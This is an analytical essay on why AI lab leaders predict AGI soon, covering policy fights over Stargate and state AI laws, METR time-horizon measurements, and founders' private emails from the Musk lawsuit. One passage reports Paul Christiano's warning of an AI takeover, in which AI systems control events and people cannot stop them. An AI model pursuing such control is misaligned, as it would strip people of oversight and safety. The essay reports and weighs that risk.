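But labs don't always respond to bold claims with bolder ones. Legg and Hassabis both publicly rejected OpenAI's suggestions that AGI had already arrived. In the game, a lab does worst when it is the only modest one, but DeepMind's leaders may have judged that a reputation for sobriety was worth more than the attention they gave up, and Google's funding allowed them to wait. The timing of Hassabis's shortest forecast still gives the rivalry view some support. It came the month after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, though Hassabis has not publicly linked the two events.

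### What critics say AGI talk does to governments

The AI Now Institute argues that appeals to AGI win political disputes because the idea is both abstract and absolute. If someone is bound to build it, a government that restrains its own companies only lets others build it first. To show how AGI's promised benefits can outweigh present harms in these disputes, the institute cites Eric Schmidt's argument that people aren't organised to stop climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AI work on the problem. According to the institute, past promoters of technical fixes had to explain how their product would help, while promoters of AGI can say that the future machine will work that out.

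The institute also thinks the prospect of AGI changes whom officials treat as experts. Nurses and teachers know how hospitals and classrooms work, but if AGI is about to transform both, officials may listen to the people building it instead. The institute describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler".

Its evidence that researchers reject the labs' claims is weaker than it looks. It cites a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, so a researcher could think scaling alone will fail and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within a few years.

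Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, go further than the institute. They argue that AGI does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and call claims about it "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". One of their examples is Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a small share of access to an AGI, instead of receiving the income that others have proposed. They also write that promises of AGI motivated Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and helped motivate a proposed ban on state AI laws.

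Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that AGI is an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He objects to the fears about AGI as much as the hopes. He thinks they rest on three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence could be general without limit, that machines would develop goals of their own, and that being good at calculating would give a machine power over the physical world. He would rather governments deal with particular uses of AI, often through the laws and agencies that already cover them.

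The AI Now Institute fears that governments waiting for AGI will neglect the harms of present systems. Mueller's argument implies that they may also write rules for a machine that will never exist. If AGI is near, his advice is risky, because agencies that each regulate one use of AI could miss dangers from a system able to do nearly everything. His case depends much more than the institute's on the forecasts being wrong, since a government could neglect present harms even if AGI were two years away.

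None of these critics traces a lab leader's forecast to a vote or a budget. To show that a forecast changed a policy, they would need evidence that officials relied on the forecast and would otherwise have chosen differently.

### Stargate

The day after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate at the White House. OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle said they would invest $100 billion in American data centres immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. According to Just Security, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said at the event that AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Altman also mentioned AGI but gave no date. RTÉ's *Trump announces private-sector $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure* quotes him telling Trump that the companies couldn't build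 it in America without the president.

The forecast probably did little to bring about the project. Oracle's chairman said at the launch that builders were already at work in Texas, and RTÉ notes that The Information had reported plans for a $100 billion data centre called Stargate ten months earlier. The money was private. Son told Trump that he had promised $100 billion the month before, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. If that is accurate, the headline figure grew through bargaining between the two men.

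Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help with electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025). But he spoke mostly about jobs, buildings and power plants, and Biden had already ordered the leasing of federal land for AI data centres a week before leaving office. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) opens with American leadership, jobs and national security, and doesn't mention AGI until near the end. The company seems to have thought these reasons were the most likely to persuade its audience.

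Hanna and Bender may still be right that AGI motivated Stargate, since OpenAI wanted the data centres partly because it expected to build AGI with them. But the forecast would then be a reason for the companies to spend money, not a means of influencing the government.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and two of Trump's technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

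The recorded arguments were mostly about present problems. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican opponents warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to states' rights. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was concerned about children's online safety and consumer privacy. She agreed to a compromise that would have cut the ban on state AI regulation to five years and exempted some laws, but it collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

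Amodei, who opposed the ban, made the clearest claim in this dispute that powerful AI is near. He argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year ban on state regulation was far too blunt. The same forecast could support either side, because someone who thinks AGI is near may want to clear the way for it or may want every legislature free to react. Hanna and Bender, writing before the Senate vote, offered no evidence that promises of AGI had persuaded the House members who voted for the bill, and those promises didn't persuade the Senate.

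Republicans tried again in November 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would freeze state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state laws since the previous December.

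Between May 2025 and June 2026, lab leaders' forecasts became bolder and their timelines shorter, while the proposed freeze shrank from ten years to three and came with audits. Many other things changed over that year, including state laws and public opinion. But if bold forecasts had been an effective way to avoid regulation, we would expect the labs' allies to have asked for more over time.

### Competition with China

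OpenAI made its most direct appeal to the government in a March 2025 letter, after the White House asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that American AI was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He gave no date for AGI itself, so his claim was weaker than Son's. As evidence, he wrote that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark and now took one or two.

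In his letter, Lehane used this race to support several requests. He pointed to 781 AI bills in the states and proposed relief from some state rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal testing. He also wanted to protect labs' ability to train models on copyrighted material, since Chinese companies would probably use it anyway. He took the recent release of R1, a strong reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to show that America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

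AGI makes the argument about China much stronger. If AI were ordinary software, a country that fell a year behind would lose some sales and could catch up. But if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting military and economic lead, a delay of a few months could matter enormously, and even a sensible safety rule might seem to slow development too much. Vertesi and colleagues note that people who make this case like to invoke the Manhattan Project and the space race, but leave out the guilt of many nuclear scientists and their later work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

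OpenAI's position had also changed. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license the developers of powerful models. Two years later, OpenAI was citing China as a reason it should escape copyright rules (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). OpenAI's leaders believed that AGI was coming both times, so that belief alone can't explain what they asked for.

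The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. It recommended withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, but added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. This is hard to credit to OpenAI's talk of AGI, because the White House received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Google also asked it to override the states, complaining of a "chaotic patchwork" of rules. And Trump had already made American dominance in AI official policy in January, two months before Lehane wrote.

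A small difference in wording suggests that OpenAI considered the term "AGI" more useful with some audiences than others. In the letter, Lehane wrote of the freedom to benefit from "AGI", but the matching sentence on OpenAI's public web page about the proposals refers to "AI as it advances". The company may have revised the page later, so this is only a hint.

American politicians can also fear a foreign rival even if AGI isn't near. The US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, its answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, at a time when few people expected general AI soon. The AI Now Institute cites that programme as a warning about grand promises, but it is equally good evidence that competition can attract government funding without a claim that general AI is near.

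### A forecast in a European speech

The best-documented case of influence is European. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked in a freedom of information request where the forecast came from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang.

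The group called these statements marketing. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the speech.

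But L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that, besides company heads, the Commission named Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and cited the scientific literature and its own staff's knowledge. Bengio has no AI products to sell and is best known today for warning about the technology. His inclusion makes it harder to say that marketing alone produced the forecast.

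Von der Leyen's wording had also become stronger over a few months. In her February 2025 *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, which left listeners free to ask who these people were and what they stood to gain. By May, she was saying "we" instead of "some", so the forecast seemed to have the Commission's own authority.

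The forecast's effect on spending is less clear. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point out that in its AI Continent plan the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They connect this expectation to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity. But the Commission had announced €20 billion for four AI "gigafactories" at the time of the February summit, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than 60 European companies were backing a separate investment drive. Europe had commercial reasons to build data centres whether or not AI was about to reason like a person. The lab leaders' forecasts reached the top of the Commission, but nobody has shown that Europe would have spent less without them.

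### Regulation, hostility and demands for a ban

The main reply to this view is that bold claims can also hurt labs, because a company that says it expects to soon build something smarter than people gives governments an obvious reason to control it. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few industries trying to avoid regulation have described their products as this dangerous. Some labs have since called for a slowdown.

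Others have taken the warnings further than the labs wanted. Combs reports that in October 2025 hundreds of prominent people, including Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon, signed a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence. Warnings about ordinary office software would have been unlikely to unite people with such different politics. After the midterm elections of 2026, Smith (2026) expected in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

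Vertesi and colleagues doubt that regulation always hurts the labs. They note that railway owners who helped to write the laws found that those laws could favour established companies over newcomers. The licences Altman proposed in 2023 might have done the same. This argument is plausible for rules that every developer must follow, because a large company can pay for lawyers more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing for the audits in the 2026 draft bill, which would apply to four leading labs but not to their smaller rivals.

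Backlash may still fail to discourage bold forecasts, because rivals share the harm. If Altman's prediction helps OpenAI win a customer from Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the revenue, but a law prompted by alarm at the prediction would bind both companies. In the two-lab game, each lab loses half a point to suspicion for every bold forecast either lab makes. That loss would have to more than triple, to over 1.5 points, before a lab did better by being modest.

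Governments can also single out one company. In June 2026 American authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Such an order mainly hurts one lab while its competitors go on selling, so the fear of it should deter a lab from bold claims much more than the fear of a general law. But the officials were worried about the models' ability to find security flaws in software, so Anthropic would have faced the same problem if Amodei had never made a forecast.

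## The view that labs report what they see

The simplest explanation for the labs' claims is that they are honest reports from the people who build AI, who are the first to notice how quickly it has improved. If this explanation is right, lab leaders would expect AGI soon even if they had nothing to gain from saying so, though money, recruitment and rivalry may affect how often they talk about it.

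### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers hire skilled professionals to do self-contained computing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve to predict the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

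A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

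The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. It attributed the rise mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

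Any single horizon estimate is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often estimated how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. The speed of the trend is better established. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for errors in those human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

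Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, unlike most paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and the score is the share of projects on which judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But each project starts from a finished brief, so the index doesn't measure whether an agent can find out what a client needs.

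AI also began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs came in versions that a proof-checking program could verify, so nobody has to trust either lab.

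The successes came with many failures. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them (about 9 percent). Hassabis's definition of AGI also requires more than solving problems that people have already posed.

### From longer tasks to general AI

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a task length that seems long enough and extends the curve:

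months to wait = d × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so task length must double about 6.2 times to go from 27 hours to a year of work. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would be able to do half of all year-long tasks of the kind METR uses in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. That is close to the short end of the two to three years that Hassabis gave in October.

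*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used similar reasoning to suggest a median timeline of three years to AGI. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, but the essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that labs had made quick gains by devoting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and couldn't keep raising that share for long. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

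The argument is weakest where it moves from software to other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer at once, and labs have concentrated on that kind of work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A forecaster who extends METR's curve to AGI must assume that skill at checkable work carries over to choosing a research question or running a school.

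METR has begun to test this. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too. METR had earlier found similar exponential growth outside software, from different starting points. If that holds, hard-to-score work will delay AGI but not prevent it.

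Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the delay could be long. He compared extrapolations of METR's curve with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. One extrapolation put the horizon of the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours for tasks completed 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When Naam compared figures for the same models, the gap was 33-fold.

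Some of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50 percent success, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is always shorter. The gap is also much smaller at 50 percent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their 50 percent horizon on such work is therefore probably close to three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses, and these would lower the success rate at any task length.

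The table shows how much these disagreements affect the date. It assumes the trend continues unchanged, and the lower rows start from a horizon 33 times shorter than METR's.

| Illustrative horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 49 minutes | 3.6 months | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 |
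| 49 minutes | 7 months | Spring 2031 | Mid-2033 |

If growth stays fast, even a very large gap between tests and real work delays AI's ability to do year-long tasks by only about a year and a half. Naam's claim that growth is also slower is therefore more damaging. He found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether growth is slower, but such figures will be a better guide to AGI than METR's curve if OpenAI and Google keep publishing them.

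### What insiders see first

Lab employees also have evidence that other people lack. They use models months before release, see how scores rise during training, and watch AI take over parts of their own work.

GPT-4 is a well-documented case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to its system card, a report on the model's risks. The company released ChatGPT that November, running on the weaker GPT-3.5, and didn't announce GPT-4 until March 2023. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom tenth. So when Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, OpenAI had known for about six months roughly what GPT-4 could do, evidence that readers who judged the essay by ChatGPT didn't have.

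Labs can now also see how much AI speeds up AI research. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it expected overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

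OpenAI's November follow-up is subtitled "The jagged frontier", which refers to AI's uneven abilities. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Some of the company's top researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. OpenAI would be unlikely to spend that much on one person's agents if it were only pretending to be confident in them.

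Outsiders rarely get to examine a lab's private evidence, but METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects AI to be very dangerous, wrote that many people had shortened their timelines because of the report.

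METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is good evidence for the view that labs report what they see, because outside evaluators examined the company's evidence and agreed that progress was accelerating. Their conclusion is hard to check, though. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so an insider can see more than the public and still not know when AGI will arrive.

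Insiders' seeing GPT-4 seven months early also can't by itself explain a gap of nearly twenty years between the lab leaders' dates and those in the 2023 survey. The researchers surveyed must also have used a stricter definition or read the public evidence differently. If the public evidence has since become much stronger, people outside the labs should have shortened their timelines too.

### Short timelines outside the labs

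In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. A week later he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, unless the industry slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two recent developments had changed his view: the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and METR's findings at Anthropic.

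Christiano is something of an insider. He used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, as Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano*, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he sits on the safety committee. In between, he headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where METR began as an evaluation team, so even the independent evidence he cites comes from people he once worked with. But he said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he called on labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which is advice that a company trying to raise money or beat its rivals would not want.

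According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it. He worked for Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. His student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Hinton has spent his career on neural networks and may be inclined to think well of them, but in 2018 he did not think AGI was close. He changed his mind as the models improved.

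Two speakers at a lecture series about AI risk are not a fair sample of experts, and a sceptic's timeline is more informative. Gary Marcus, one of the most persistent critics of the labs' methods, thought in 2025 that AGI was probably 8 to 15 years away. That is much later than the labs' dates but earlier than the survey's date of 2047. Marcus is known for saying that the labs exaggerate, so a wish to please them can't explain his forecast.

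### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one like electricity or the internet, with very large effects that take decades to arrive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they clarify the argument and compare it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They are expanding the argument into a book due in 2027.

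They divide the history of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, illustrates the stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, making a good research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, and each later stage has its own delays. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took decades.

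High benchmark scores don't refute this argument, because it is about what happens after a model can do something. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful. A law firm can't rely on a tool that gets one case in five wrong, however difficult the other four were. OpenAI's figures fit this well, since its agents' horizon falls from around three hours to about 12 minutes when the required success rate rises from roughly half to 80 percent. In November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models did poorly on them, Newsroom America reported.

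Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that superintelligence as usually described is an incoherent idea.

Their argument that AI will spread slowly contradicts the labs more under some definitions of AGI than others. Under Hassabis's definition, a system could have every human cognitive ability in 2029 while most hospitals and law firms still worked much as before. In that case, slow adoption would disprove the labs' promises about abundance, but not their predicted dates for AGI. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by an economic test, and a firm can only learn whether a system passes that test by trying the system on real work.

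Two developments count against the view that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which means many customers are buying AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that buying a tool is much easier than reorganising a business around it, and that programmers adopt software faster than most people do. The use of AI in AI research is a stronger objection. A lab that builds a better model can start using it the same day, without waiting for doctors, courts or customers, and METR's findings suggest that this already speeds up progress at Anthropic. If AI research can accelerate mostly inside the labs, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay AGI much. But the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe will affect the labs too if research needs scarce chips, slow experiments and human judgement about which ideas to pursue.

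### Evidence, emphasis and early confidence

The evidence explains some changes in the labs' forecasts very well. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, which contains his "few thousand days" forecast, eleven days after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would have grown nearly sixfold during the nine months in which Hassabis shortened his forecast. Progress that fast could easily have changed his mind.

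This view explains the labs' early confidence less well. OpenAI made AGI its official goal in 2018 and was already offering investors the prospect of it in 2019, when its best language model was GPT-2. METR later estimated that GPT-2 had a time horizon of only a few seconds. No lab had yet seen a system that came close to AGI, so any reasons to expect it were theories about the future. Those reasons could still have been good, and Leike's 2019 argument that larger models would keep improving has held up well. For the founders, the measurements of 2025 and 2026 confirmed an existing belief.

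Lab leaders can also choose how to describe the same evidence. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at a product launch on 3 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI's account of its own research described the same models as the equivalent of an intern, working on well-defined tasks while people set the priorities and judged the results. Both descriptions could be sincere, but an executive who only wanted to convey what the company had measured would have had little reason to prefer Brockman's.

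The labs' publications are another sign of their motives. OpenAI released figures that show its agents failing at three quarters of one important kind of coding, which is what we would expect from a company that reports what it sees. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, but held back most of the best evidence for it. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details would help competitors, is plausible, but the public still has to take the most important part of the company's case on trust.

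## Whether the speakers believe what they say

An executive can say that AGI is near to raise money, hire staff or outshine a rival without believing it. Selection of believers, a shared worldview and honest reporting would each explain why people inside the labs expect AGI soon, so these explanations would fail if lab leaders privately thought it was thirty years away. A lack of outside checks would protect sincere and insincere forecasters equally.

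Diehl makes the bluntest case for insincerity. His essay on kayfabe opens by saying that industry leaders who talk about AGI "are not sincere", which he thinks most people know. Later, he is less sure, allowing that some participants are "genuinely convinced" while others play along, and he calls the arrangement "less a conscious deception" than a story that sustains itself. He cites no private remarks by lab leaders that would show which group they belong to.

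Such remarks exist, as do forecasts made before there was money in AGI and a record of what people have given up for their beliefs.

### Forecasts from before the money

In December 2009, before DeepMind existed, Shane Legg was a researcher at University College London. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a yearly blog review of his own predictions, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out the odds more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the probability-weighted average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. His main reasons were that supercomputers were getting exponentially faster and that neuroscientists were finding learning methods in the brain that machine-learning researchers already used.

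In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed the same fields had similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection bias. He also wrote that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg spoke to only 50 people at a futurist meeting in London that Halloween and closed with a slide about an AGI scenario for the early 2020s.

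At the end of 2011, Legg left his forecast unchanged and specified the shape of its probability curve, which implies an even chance of AGI by about 2027. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that he gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028. The two definitions of AGI may differ a little, but the date he gave even odds had moved by only about a year in fourteen years. During that time, Google bought his company and AI became one of the largest industries in the world. He published the original date before the sale, so money from it can't have produced his forecast.

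Legg's forecast has stayed steady for fourteen years, either because he was right early or because he has interpreted new evidence to fit what he already expected. People also remember his old posts because the date now looks plausible, and they have forgotten anyone who predicted AGI for 2015 with equal sincerity. His record is therefore better evidence of his own honesty than of how well early believers forecast.

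### The correspondence in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that Altman and Brockman had deceived him when they turned a charity into a business. The court case and OpenAI's public replies to it revealed emails and notes that the founders had never meant to publish. The table lists what several of the founders expected of AGI.

| Date | Writer and recipient | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
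| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | Humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk to OpenAI's leaders | DeepMind's chance of success probably passes 10 percent within two to three years |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Enough computing power for AGI in as little as four years, and the right algorithm two to four years later |
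| 31 January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, to Musk | Computing power is necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient |
| 23 April 2018 | Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, to Musk | A program's rapid progress at the video game Dota 2 has made OpenAI staff worry that AGI is closer than they thought |

Sutskever's email is the most detailed, and its dates imply that AGI would arrive between about 2023 and 2025. He also thought that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem, and convincing chatbots would exist. The chatbots came two years late, proofs of such theorems came about six years late, and robotics is still unsolved. In a passage that OpenAI later published, he wrote that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, which is a smaller sum than OpenAI lost in the third quarter of 2026.

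These forecasts were private but not disinterested, because the email was partly a pitch for funding. Musk was OpenAI's most important donor, and Sutskever told him in the same email that securing funds was the biggest part of the plan outside the team's control.

A letter that Sutskever and Brockman sent on 20 September 2017 is better evidence, because it put Musk's funding at risk. The founders were negotiating a for-profit company in which Musk would have had initial control. Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (also quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They admitted that they had not thought seriously about the implications of success, because doing so had seemed hubristic. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied nine minutes later that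 he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

They might simply not have wanted Musk as a boss, and cited AGI because it was a more dignified reason. Brockman's personal notes partly support that reading. In the same month, he wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that he later accepted under questioning that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation that "definitely mattered". But nothing in the notes suggests that he thought AGI was a fiction. Within a few weeks he worried about an AGI dictatorship and about his own fortune, and both concerns seem to have been sincere.

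The fear of DeepMind among OpenAI's founders is just as hard to explain unless they believed AGI could be built. On 22 February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He was approving higher pay for researchers at the time, so the fear cost him money. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes anxiety about Hassabis as a recurring theme in the trial documents. This went beyond ordinary business rivalry, because the founders were afraid of what Hassabis might do with AGI, and people don't usually worry about who will control a machine they think nobody can build.

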